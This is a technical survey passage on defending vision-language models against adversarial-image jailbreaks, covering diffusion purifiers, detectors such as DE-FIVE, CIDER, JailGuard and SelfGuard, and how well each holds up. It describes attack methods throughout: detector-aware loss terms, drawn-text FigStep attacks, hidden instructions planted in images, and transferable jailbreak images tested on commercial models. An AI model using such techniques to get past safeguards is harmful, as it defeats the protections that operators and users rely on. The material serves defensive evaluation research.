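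*ADBM* tested DiffPure more fully and found that its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42% to 49% under attacks bounded at 8/255, compared with 88% to 92% on clean images. Adding more noise during purification improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. DiffPure kept about half of its accuracy under attack, far more than the 9% that PixelDefend kept.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that the result can depend heavily on the attack. The first attack on a diffusion purifier, whose gradients contained no useful information, left a classifier with 69% accuracy, about the same as adding random noise to the images. A second attack reduced accuracy to about 20%, from 70.7% without an attack, but took two days on two A100 processors.

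*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) concludes that attacks using gradients through the whole denoising process can break diffusion-based defences. The survey also notes that nobody had published a successful adaptive attack on CoDefend, a diffusion-based defence for multimodal models. Because other defences of this kind have been broken, the absence of a published attack is only weak evidence that CoDefend is robust.

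Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP with an adaptive attack that needed much less computation because it calculated gradients as if the purifier returned the picture unchanged. Even when the attack averaged over three random draws, LLaVA's caption score with DiffCAP fell only from 122.2 to 114.9. This approximation works when a purifier changes pictures slightly, but diffusion can change them a lot, so the attack may have failed because its gradients were poor.

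### An attack on a shopping agent

Lin and colleagues ran a stronger test on Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked the model to choose a product from a web page with five product photos, while an attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the model choose it. The alteration was visible, but people could still recognize the product. The attacker had full access to the VLM and, in the adaptive tests, to the purifier. For diffusion purifiers, the adaptive attack computed gradients through every denoising step.

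The main purifier, DC-4, is a fast version of an earlier method, Divide-and-Conquer. It adds more noise to the parts of the image that the VLM's vision encoder responds to most strongly. The table shows how often the model chose the right product on 60 attacked pages, and by how many percentage points each defence reduced accuracy on clean pages.

| Defence | Cost on clean pages | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
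|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise only | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Diffusion held up much better than the low-compute transformations, even against an attacker who knew about it. The figures in the last column are upper limits, because a longer search might lower them. On 20 pages, the researchers tripled the number of steps in one adaptive attack and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95% to 80% with the same noise everywhere, but only from 97.5% to 95% with DC-4.

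DiffCAP barely helped against attackers who didn't know about it. Accuracy was 30.0% with DiffCAP, while the attack failed on 17 of the 60 pages (28.3%) with no defence. A fixed amount of noise that lowered accuracy on clean pages by the same one percentage point kept accuracy under attack at 51.7%. DiffCAP probably stopped too early because smooth, broad patterns did not make the features unstable. On a subset of 20 pages, the adaptive attack cut DiffCAP's accuracy from 25% to 10%. Removing noise targeting from DC-4 changed accuracy by only about three points.

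The purifier often stopped an attack without removing most of the pattern. For smooth, broad patterns, a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared changes) remained in the attacked photo after DC-4. Slightly altering the pattern was apparently enough to disable it, much as changing a few characters can disable a GCG suffix.

These attacks changed which product the model chose and did not try to elicit harmful answers, so the accuracies don't translate directly into jailbreak rates. They also had to keep the product recognizable, whereas a user attempting a jailbreak can send any image. When Lin and colleagues raised the bound to 128/255 on ten pages, accuracy under adaptive attack fell to 30% with DC-4 and 35% with the same noise everywhere.

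## What do detectors of adversarial images measure?

Detectors of adversarial images check for unusual frequencies in the pixels, a change in the picture's meaning after denoising or redrawing, disagreement among a VLM's answers to altered copies, or characteristic patterns in the VLM's internal activations. Unlike purification, detection doesn't alter the picture, so small text in harmless photographs that pass stays readable. Researchers report very high scores for several detectors, but many of the tests paired attack images with harmful requests and harmless images with harmless questions. A detector could therefore score well without finding anything in the picture.

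### Frequencies in the pixels

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves capture smooth shading, and fine ones capture edges, texture and noise. Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, calculate a score from the strengths of these waves, without using the VLM at all. One half of the score is the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy:

R = E_high / E_low

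Energy here is the sum of the squared strengths, and only the roughly 200 broadest waves count as low-frequency. The other half measures how evenly the strength is spread. If q is one wave's share of the total strength, then

T = Σ q log q

which is entropy without its usual minus sign. The Fourier score is the average of R and T.

An even spread lowers T, although Zhong and colleagues describe it as raising T. For example, in a picture with only four waves, T would be about −0.94 if their shares were 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and −1.39 if the shares were equal. Fine texture increases R but usually lowers T, so the two partly cancel when averaged. Most of the signal comes from T. On jailbreak images for LLaVA-1.6, the AUROC was 0.650 for R alone, 0.843 for T alone, and 0.873 for their average.

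The method builds on earlier findings that attacks on image classifiers weaken an image's high frequencies. But blurring, resizing and JPEG compression also change the balance of frequencies, so a fair test has to process attack images and harmless images in the same way. Zhong and colleagues don't describe doing so. If the attack program saved every image at one size while the harmless photographs kept their original compression, the score could partly reflect differences in size and compression.

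### Changes in meaning after denoising or redrawing

CIDER uses a diffusion model, as purification does, but only to see how much the picture's meaning changes. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an optimized image carries some of the meaning of harmful requests. One encoder turns the request into a vector and another does the same for the picture. CIDER then denoises the picture in stages and calculates

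drop = cos(request, original picture) − cos(request, denoised picture)

where cos is cosine similarity. It flags the input if the drop exceeds a threshold at any stage. The similarity to the original picture alone wasn't enough, because it varied so much from request to request that attack images and harmless ones overlapped.

CIDER caught 79.7% of 800 attack inputs and added about a second per input. It cut the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 60% to zero. But the inputs combined 160 harmful requests with what must have been only five attack images, so the test provides little evidence of how results vary between images.

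CIDER's false alarms are a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of harmless pictures would pass, but they paired those pictures with harmful requests. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about pictures, CIDER lowered the VLMs' scores by about 30%, which suggests that it flagged far more than 5% of ordinary inputs. When the researchers had CIDER pass the denoised picture to the VLM instead of refusing the request, scores barely fell, but much of the protection was lost.

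MirrorCheck, by Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), compares the input image with one that an image generator draws from the VLM's caption. One or more encoders measure how similar the two images are. If an attack makes the VLM describe a dog as a bus, the generator draws a bus and the similarity is low. Detection accuracy reached 99% on one attack of this kind but was only about 67% on MiniGPT-4. Checking an image took about 15 seconds, or 1.2 seconds with fewer drawing steps and slightly worse detection.

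A VLM can recognize the panda in a jailbreak image, caption it correctly and still answer a request it should refuse. The image that MirrorCheck redraws from that caption will then match the original. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect MirrorCheck to catch jailbreak images, unless the pattern also disrupts captioning.

### Disagreement among answers

*JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) alters copies of an input, gives each copy to the model and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It has 18 kinds of alteration for text and images, and combines several of them by default. The reasoning resembles SmoothLLM's. A fragile attack will work on some copies and fail on others, so the answers will mix compliance and refusal. A harmless question should get much the same answer every time.

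The signal disappears if the attack still works after every alteration, or if the model seldom refuses. In tests by Xu and colleagues, JailGuard caught 94% of attacks on GPT-4V, a commercial model, but only 32% on InstructBLIP, which they describe as poorly aligned. In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024), JailGuard lowered the success rate of one optimized-image attack only from 28% to 21% on one version of LLaVA and from 34% to 26% on another. Harmless requests with many good answers, such as one for a story about a photograph, could also produce disagreement. Xu and colleagues also found that a reply took about eight times as long, because the VLM has to answer every copy.

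### Directions in the model's activations

A VLM's internal activations are the vectors that its layers compute while it reads an input. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, use just one of these, the last layer's vector E for the final input token. They collected 500 pairs of inputs, each consisting of the same question with an attack image and with a harmless one, and averaged the differences:

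D = mean(E_attack − E_harmless)

A new input's score is the length of its vector E along the direction D:

score = E · D / ‖D‖

The threshold is the average score of all the training inputs. For example, suppose vectors had only two entries, and the averages were (5, 2) for attacks and (1, 2) for harmless inputs. Then D is (4, 0), the score is the first entry, and the threshold is 3. An input at (4, 7) would score 4 and trigger the detector. The calculation needs one pass through the model, without generating an answer, and took 0.14 seconds on LLaVA.

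On three test sets, the detector was right on 84%, 94% and 71% of inputs to LLaVA, and on 99%, 81% and 100% of inputs to MiniGPT-4. In its worst test, it caught 43% of the attacks. The direction still separated most of the inputs in that test, but the threshold from the training set was too high. A lower threshold, which the researchers picked after seeing the scores, would have caught 88% of the attacks. Their figures imply that it would also have raised the false positive rate from about 1% to about 7%.

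This test is unusually informative because both inputs in a pair contain the same question, so a detector can't succeed by noticing harmful wording. JailGuard was right only 46% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, Huang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the attack image drew a harmful answer and the harmless image didn't, so the direction may represent whether the model is about to comply rather than anything specific to altered pixels. The direction also depends on the model. After the researchers fitted a conversion between the vectors of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, a direction from MiniGPT-4 was only 64% to 75% accurate on LLaVA, though the reverse transfer was 78% to 97% accurate.

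DE-FIVE adds a second score of this general kind to its Fourier score. It makes 50 copies of the picture, each with a random 99% masked, averages the vision encoder's vectors for them, and subtracts the vector for the original. It then measures the cosine similarity between the result and the average result for 32 known attack images. With 99% of each picture hidden, the encoder may produce nearly the same vectors for copies of quite different pictures. If so, the subtraction changes little, and the score mostly indicates whether the new picture resembles the 32 known attacks.

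VLMGuard instead learns from an unlabelled mixture of harmless and malicious inputs. It uses the activations to estimate how malicious each input is, then trains a classifier on those estimates. According to Zhong and colleagues, it works well only if the developer chooses a suitable ratio of harmless to malicious inputs, which is hard to know in advance.

Other detectors in this group look for signs that the model itself recognizes a request as harmful. HiddenDetect compares activations in selected layers with a pattern associated with refusal words. GradSafe uses gradients instead of activations, and checks whether an input affects the parameters most relevant to safety as known unsafe prompts do. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), trains a simple classifier for every layer, which estimates the probability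 that the request is unsafe:

C(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Here e is the layer's activation vector, w and b are learned, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. The detector collects the probabilities from all the reliable layers into a list. An autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, is trained only on lists from harmless inputs. If it reconstructs a new list badly, the detector flags the input.

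The training data contain plainly harmful requests but no jailbreaks. The method can still detect jailbreaks because an attack that changes the final answer often leaves traces in earlier layers. On average, attacked inputs had higher unsafe probabilities than harmless inputs but lower ones than plainly harmful requests.

### The June 2026 comparison

Zhong and colleagues compared DE-FIVE with five other detectors on images made with the method of Qi and colleagues. The AUROCs were:

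| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity | 0.693 | 0.944 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.833 | 0.739 |
| JailGuard | 0.885 | 0.829 |
| GradSafe | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| VLMGuard | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DE-FIVE | 0.952 | 0.960 |

Strangely, text perplexity came last on LLaVA-1.6 but third on Phi-3, ahead of three detectors with access to the picture or the model's gradients. Since neither model assigns probabilities to image vectors, the score must come from text. Zhong and colleagues cite the filter of Alon and Kamfonas, which scores prompts with GPT-2. Unmodified, that filter would give a prompt the same score whichever VLM was under attack. The test paired each picture with 50 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. If all the pictures shared the same prompts, a detector that scored only the prompts could not separate attack images from harmless ones, and its AUROC would be 0.5.

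The researchers don't specify which text they scored, but they probably scored the VLM's answers. They mention perplexity elsewhere as a way to identify anomalous responses, and their second test also suggests this. In that test, the images contained hidden instructions that changed how the VLM answered ordinary questions. On LLaVA-1.6, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.924 when the instruction was to insert spam and 0.925 when it was to change the sentiment, but only 0.623 when it was to change the formality. Scoring the questions would be unlikely to produce this difference, since only the answers depended on the instruction.

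If this is right, perplexity here measures how improbable the answer is, and an operator would have the score only after the model had written the answer. The gap between the two models would then be unsurprising, because they write different answers and assign different probabilities to the same words. For example, an attack might make Phi-3 write improbable text while LLaVA's text stays fluent. The published figures can't confirm this, and the result gives no reason to expect a perplexity filter on prompts to catch image attacks.

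### How much the comparison proves

DE-FIVE's AUROC on jailbreak images is higher than VLMGuard's by 0.009 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.003 on Phi-3. DE-FIVE's score is a weighted sum of a Fourier score and an encoder score, and Zhong and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best results in this same comparison. They gave the Fourier score a weight of 0.1 for jailbreak images and 0.2 for hidden instructions. With a weight of 0.2, the AUROC on jailbreak images falls to 0.930, below VLMGuard's. A weight of 0.1 would have kept DE-FIVE ahead on both tests with LLaVA-1.6, but an operator could not have known this beforehand.

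The same detector's score can differ between laboratories by much more than this lead. Liang and colleagues also tested three of the same detectors on LLaVA-1.6 with the attack of Qi and colleagues. In their test, MirrorCheck's AUROC was 0.933 instead of 0.833, JailGuard's was 0.723 instead of 0.885, and GradSafe's was 0.768 instead of 0.911. MirrorCheck moved from last to first among the three. The two teams used different requests and harmless pictures, and these choices evidently change the scores by more than the small gaps at the top of the table.

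The harmless pictures in the DE-FIVE tests came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects and animals. People also send VLMs screenshots, receipts, charts and drawings, which have different frequency content. The test on jailbreak images had 200 harmless pictures, and the test on hidden instructions had only 25. With 25 pictures, a single false alarm gives a false alarm rate of 4%, so that test is too small to show whether a detector is accurate enough to use.

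Each test also covered only one method of making attack images. DE-FIVE needs no training in the usual sense, but it needs 32 known attack images. These were probably made with the same method as the test images, in which case the results don't show how well it would detect attacks made another way. The researchers report no attacks designed to evade the detector.

The 50 masked copies add 50 passes through the vision encoder for every picture. This takes much less computation than having the language model write several answers, as JailGuard does, but far more than the single pass the VLM already needs. Zhong and colleagues give no timings. Using the Fourier score alone avoids the extra passes but lowers the AUROC to 0.873.

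### High scores and many false alarms

Liang and colleagues also measured how many attacks each detector caught when it could flag only 1% of harmless inputs. They used two sets of harmless inputs, from the benchmarks SEED-Bench and MM-Vet v2. For the attack of Qi and colleagues on LLaVA-1.6, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC, SEED-Bench | AUROC, MM-Vet v2 | Caught at 1% false positives, SEED-Bench |
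|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 0.349 | 0.298 | 0% |
| JailGuard | 0.723 | 0.490 | 14.0% |
| GradSafe | 0.768 | 0.537 | 38.0% |
| MirrorCheck | 0.933 | 0.920 | 8.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.993 | 0.970 | 80.2% |
| Learning to Detect | 1.000 | 0.996 | 100% |

MirrorCheck had a much higher AUROC than GradSafe but caught less than a quarter as many attacks at a 1% false positive rate. This is because the threshold for that rate depends on the few harmless inputs that look most suspicious, which means four inputs out of 400. A diagram may look very different once an image generator has redrawn it from a caption, and a handful of such pictures could push the threshold above the scores of most attacks. Even a 1% rate is high for a busy service, because attacks are so rare that most flags would be false.

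CIDER did worse than chance on the attack it was designed to detect, probably because of the text paired with the images. In its developers' tests, harmless images were paired with unrelated harmful requests, so there was little similarity between image and text for denoising to remove. Benchmark questions, by contrast, are usually about something in the image. Denoising can blur that detail and reduce the similarity more than it does for an attack image paired with an unrelated request.

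The choice of harmless inputs affects even the best detector in the table. Liang and colleagues set its threshold so that 90% of about 200 harmless inputs from a third benchmark would pass. On LLaVA-1.6 the threshold was 0.075, but the harmless MM-Vet v2 inputs had an average score of 0.107. Their average was also above the threshold on the other two VLMs. The detector probably flagged a large share of these harmless questions, although a few very high scores can raise an average. Its AUROC stayed near 1 because nearly all the attacks scored higher than the MM-Vet v2 inputs. A threshold between the two sets of scores would have worked well, but an operator would have needed data like MM-Vet v2 to find it.

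A detector's performance also depends on the VLM. On Qwen2.5-VL, MirrorCheck's AUROC for the same attack was 0.362, and HiddenDetect caught only 14.8% of attacks at 1% false positives. GradSafe improved to 92.2%. An operator who changes the underlying model therefore has to retest the detector.

### Unfamiliar attacks

A detector that has learned from known attacks may miss new ones. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) presents a detector trained on 239 harmless pairs of pictures and questions and on artificially corrupted versions of them. The corrupted versions have a mismatched picture and question, harmful phrases inserted into both, or added role-play instructions. SelfGuard converts the picture and text into vectors with CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match pictures with captions. It then combines three scores, for mismatch, harmful content and manipulative format.

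SelfGuard's AUROC was between 0.963 and 0.986 on five sets of attacks from two newer benchmarks. It was 0.854 on a set that pairs questions and pictures that are harmless separately but harmful together. On that set, HiddenDetect reached at most 0.657, and JailDAM, another detector trained only on harmless data, reached 0.585. SelfGuard took 0.058 seconds per input.

SelfGuard also did well on the optimized images of Qi and colleagues, although its training included no optimized pixels:

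| Attack image | SelfGuard | HiddenDetect | JailDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound 16/255 | 0.999 | 0.981 | 0.890 |
| Bound 32/255 | 0.964 | 0.983 | 0.789 |
| Bound 64/255 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.840 |
| No bound | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.888 |

SelfGuard's AUROC was highest on the images with the faintest alteration, where we would expect it to be lowest if SelfGuard were detecting the altered pixels. It may be responding mainly to the text, since these images are meant to get harmful requests answered. Jing and colleagues don't report testing SelfGuard on the same requests with unaltered pictures, which could have checked this. The results of Liang and colleagues may have the same explanation, because all their attack inputs contained harmful requests and their harmless inputs didn't.

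A company that wants to stop malicious users may not care whether a detector responds to the picture or to the request. But when a third party hides an instruction in a picture, the user's question is innocent, so a detector that relies on harmful wording has nothing to detect. Its scores on jailbreaks are therefore a poor guide to how well it would protect that user. In the DE-FIVE comparison, GradSafe's AUROC on LLaVA-1.6 fell from 0.911 on jailbreak images to an average of 0.652 on hidden instructions, and JailGuard's fell from 0.885 to 0.666, while DE-FIVE's stayed at about 0.95.

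SelfGuard also flagged some harmless inputs that resemble attacks: 18.3% of questions that contained alarming words, 6.9% of role-play prompts and 3.7% of questions that didn't fit their pictures. JailDAM flagged 81.7% of the questions with alarming words. In a separate test on long, templated or complicated harmless questions, SelfGuard detected 99.1% of attacks but flagged 20.2% of the harmless inputs. SelfGuard was trained without real attacks, but Jing and colleagues used some harmful examples from a known benchmark to set its threshold.

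### Harmful text drawn in a picture

Some image jailbreaks don't use optimized pixels. In the FigStep attack, the image contains the harmful request as ordinary lettering, and the accompanying message asks the VLM to respond to it. The attacker needs no gradients and no access to the model. A filter that checks only the typed message misses the request because it is in the image.

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts lettering in pictures into text, so it can recover such a request for a guard model to judge like any other prompt. Xu and colleagues note that OCR doesn't help against optimized pixels, because an altered panda photograph contains no words to read. A detector of pixel patterns may miss a clearly printed harmful request, because the pixels may look no different from those of a harmless sign or slide.

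A detector tested on drawn text could have learned to flag lettering instead of harmful content. To check for this, Jing and colleagues drew harmless questions with the same changes of font, size and colour and the same partial covering of letters as the harmful ones. SelfGuard still separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998). Its training had included harmful phrases drawn on pictures, so the attack was not entirely different from its training data.

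HiddenDetect's AUROC fell from 0.810 when the harmless inputs were ordinary pictures to 0.170 when they were drawn questions, so it usually scored the harmless questions as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The lettering may not be the only reason, because the harmless questions came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that tests whether models refuse too readily. Many of those prompts sound dangerous.

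Some attacks, such as HADES, put harmful text into a picture and also optimize the pixels. OCR could still find the text if it remained legible to the software as well as to the VLM.

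## Do these defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most defences tested against informed attackers lost much of their protection, though often not all of it. A high detection rate on existing attacks doesn't predict how well a defence will work against new attacks designed to evade it. A defence that an expert can eventually beat may still be worth running, especially if the attacker can't see it.

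### Why existing attacks are an easy test

To test a detector, researchers usually collect suffixes or images made to beat an undefended model and count how many the detector flags. The search that made them ignored the detector's score. An attacker who has the detector can add that score to the loss:

L_total = L_reply + c × max(0, s − τ)

Here L_reply is the NLL of the reply the attacker wants, s is the detector's score for the input, τ is the detector's threshold, and c is a weight. The second term is zero for any input that passes the detector, so the search then optimizes only L_reply.

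A detection rate of 99% on existing attacks means that a search which ignores the detector rarely produces an input that passes. Inputs that pass may still be easy to find. Even without changing the search, an attacker with a copy of the detector could make 300 attacks and discard the ones it flags. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

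Adaptive attacks have had mixed results against text defences and diffusion purification. GCG regained most of its success when adapted to evade a bigram perplexity filter, but suffixes built to resist retokenization did no better than ordinary ones. The best diffusion purifiers lost some of their accuracy under adaptive attack.

### Ten broken detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors of adversarial images from seven papers. The detectors protected image classifiers, and the test images were small handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Six of the ten were much less effective than believed even against an attacker who didn't know they were there. None withstood an attacker who knew everything about them.

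One of the detectors was a second neural network trained to tell adversarial digits from ordinary ones. It was 98% accurate on new attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra label, "adversarial", and searched for images that this function would label as a chosen wrong digit. The search succeeded every time, and the average distortion (distance from the original image) rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

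Another detector measured how closely an image's activations in the classifier resembled those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attack images scored as more typical than the photographs they came from, the reverse of what the detector relied on. It did better on digits, where the attack needed a distortion of 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes.

The most resilient detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied. JailGuard uses similar reasoning when it compares a VLM's answers across altered copies of an input. On CIFAR-10, the randomized detector caught 95% of attacks that ignored it. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a loss function that gradient descent optimized poorly. They then optimized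 each image against many randomized versions of the classifier at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. The attack on CIFAR-10 needed about five times as much distortion as before, but the changes were still invisible.

VLMs take much larger pictures than these, which probably helps the attacker, who has more pixel values to adjust. Several newer detectors also have scores that are easy to include in a loss. The Fourier score in DE-FIVE and the single activation direction of Huang and colleagues are short formulas whose gradients anyone with the detector can compute. Detectors that denoise or redraw the picture would be harder to attack, for the same reasons that diffusion purifiers are.

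### What a robust detector would imply

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt claims of very high detection rates. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector can turn it into a robust but impractically slow classifier.

In the proof, a detector is an image classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the altered version. The proof constructs from such a detector a classifier that always gives a label and is robust at distance ε/2.

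Suppose the new classifier receives an altered picture x̂, at most ε/2 from the original x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label, which must be correct. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. The search always finds something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever picture x′ it finds, the distances satisfy

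d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of the original, and the detector's label for it is correct.

For example, suppose a detector is robust at 8/255 and a pixel has the value 120. An attacker limited to 4/255 might change it to 124. The search then considers values from 120 to 128, all within 8 of the original. The same idea applies to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

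The search makes the classifier impractical. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has nine possible levels, so the search would have to cover about 10²⁹³¹ images, and no known shortcut is guaranteed to work on a neural network.

A slow classifier is still informative, because it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing time, seems to limit how robust classifiers can be. If so, robust detection at 8/255 should surprise us as much as robust classification at 4/255 would. He checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best that existed. One detector was claimed to be 75% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a distortion of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier that is 75% accurate at 1.45, but the best known classifier was only 30% accurate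 at that distortion.

The theorem doesn't prove that any of those 12 claims was false, since a detector's developers could have made a breakthrough without noticing. Tramèr thinks it more likely that most of them had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. Mathematically guaranteed robustness figures for classification and detection match closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255.

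The theorem does not apply well to jailbreaks. It assumes that the attack stays within some distance of an ordinary picture, but a malicious user can send coloured static. It also assumes that the classifier must recover a correct label that the attack has hidden. But the right response to a harmful request is a refusal, so a system that flags the input can refuse without working out what the unaltered picture was.

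The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so one could try it on text by counting edited tokens. But 20 edits can turn most short harmless requests into harmful ones, so nearby texts don't share a correct response the way nearby photographs do.

The theorem is more useful when a third party plants faintly altered photographs. If a detector were robust at 16/255 for a VLM that identifies products, a slow procedure could correctly identify any product in a photograph altered by up to 8/255. Anyone who claims to have such a detector should therefore be ready to defend the claim that such a procedure exists.

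### Adaptive tests on current models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that an assistant reads). Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although developers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

In a September 2026 test on recent VLMs, a defence lost some of its effectiveness. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that fill the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. In the image version, the attacker also alters the pictures in those examples. The defence uses a small classifier to score how harmful the whole prompt seems. It refuses prompts with high scores and adds examples of safe behaviour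 to prompts with medium scores.

The researchers then let the attacker optimize the input to lower the classifier's score while keeping the jailbreak effective. The attack success rates for images, with the largest perturbation tested in the last two columns, were:

| Model | No defence | Defence, attack unchanged | Defence, detector-aware attack | Hardened detector, same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
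| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.6% | 33.9% | 61.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.9% | 31.6% | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.9% | 24.4% | 46.4% | 39.8% |
| Kimi-VL | 51.3% | 24.5% | 47.3% | 40.5% |

Against the ordinary detector, the detector-aware attack undid at least 80% of the defence's gain on four of the five models. On the fifth, Qwen3-VL-8B, it undid about two-thirds, and hardening the detector reduced that to about half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, which is reasonable for Qwen3-VL-8B, the most favourable case.

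The attack's success rate was also still rising at the largest perturbation tested. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 32.2%, 38.2%, 43.7% and 46.8% at perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so larger ones might well have succeeded more often. The attack was black-box, and an attacker with the detector's weights could perhaps do better. The success rate of text attacks rose similarly on that model, from 24.4% to 45.2%.

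This detector looks for harmful content rather than signs of altered pixels, so the test doesn't directly measure detectors of adversarial images. It does show that a detector can cut a recent model's ASR by more than half but lose most of that benefit when the attacker accounts for the detector.

### What an imperfect defence still achieves

An attacker who must beat both a detector and the model has less freedom and usually succeeds less often, as Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov found with Llama Guard 3. The search may also need more computing time or more visible changes, as it did against Carlini and Wagner's randomized detector.

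How much it helps to make attacks harder depends on the attacker. It may be enough to stop a curious person or someone who copies attacks from the internet. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on it, because a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does. An attacker also needs to find a suffix or image only once if it works on many requests, and can share it with others. An operator can make such attacks less useful by retraining or replacing the detector often, though this takes resources too.

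Keeping part of the system secret helps more, but the benefit is limited if the general method is public. Carlini and Wagner tested this with the randomized detector. Their attacker knew how the hidden system worked but not its parameters, so they trained a substitute on different data and attacked that. On digits, 90% of the resulting images also beat the hidden system. Raising the distortion by 15% increased this to 98%.

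An attacker who can't run a private copy of the defence also has to test attacks on the live service, where the operator can see them. Most early attempts will fail. Even a detector with too many false alarms to block prompts can help identify such an attacker or send suspicious inputs to a second check. Adding more checks improves protection much only if the same attack doesn't defeat them all, so a second detector that relies on the same signal as the first adds little.

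### Do optimized images work on hidden models?

Commercial developers usually keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders can't compute gradients through them. As the 2026 survey by Jain and colleagues explains, the attacker must either send the target many queries or optimize the attack on another model and hope it transfers. Text suffixes transferred to commercial chatbots as early as 2023. Images are much easier to optimize than text when the attacker has the weights, but at first they transferred far worse.

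In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early test of whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open VLMs. An image optimized against one model always jailbroke that model within 500 gradient steps, but had little or no effect on any other. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight in about as many steps, but still failed on models outside the group.

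Jain and colleagues warn in their survey that a VLM built on a published vision encoder can inherit the encoder's weaknesses. But in tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, jailbreak images didn't transfer any better between models that shared an encoder or a language model.

Attack images did transfer between models that were nearly copies of each other. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized an image on one VLM and tested it on others that had started from identical parameters but trained on additional data. The image raised the harmfulness score of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was optimized on. Further training on the same data gradually weakened the effect. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together worked almost as well as attacking the target itself, except when the target's developers had trained it in two stages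 instead of one. A company that releases an open model and runs a slightly modified version as a service therefore gets much less protection from keeping that version secret.

Schaeffer and colleagues were careful to say that transferable image attacks might exist, and researchers have since found some. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimized a single image on Qwen2-VL and tried it on three small commercial models. The image is a visible pattern and not a faintly altered photograph. For comparison, they also tested an image made with the older method of Qi and colleagues:

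| Model | No attack | Older optimized image | New optimized image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 22.5% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Average | 20.0% | 11.5% | 32.3% |

The older image made the models less likely to comply than they were with no attack. The new one raised the average compliance rate by about 12 percentage points. Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 50 requests, so the gain was five to seven extra successes per model.

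Some of that gain may come from the wording of the request, which the attack also changes. On four open models that Cui and colleagues had not used to make the image, requests from AdvBench succeeded 6.3% of the time with no attack, 25.5% with the new wording alone and 57.6% with both the new wording and the image. Most of the effect of the wording came from one weakly protected model, LLaVA, so the wording may matter less on commercial systems. The image clearly transferred between open models, but how much it contributed on the commercial ones is uncertain.

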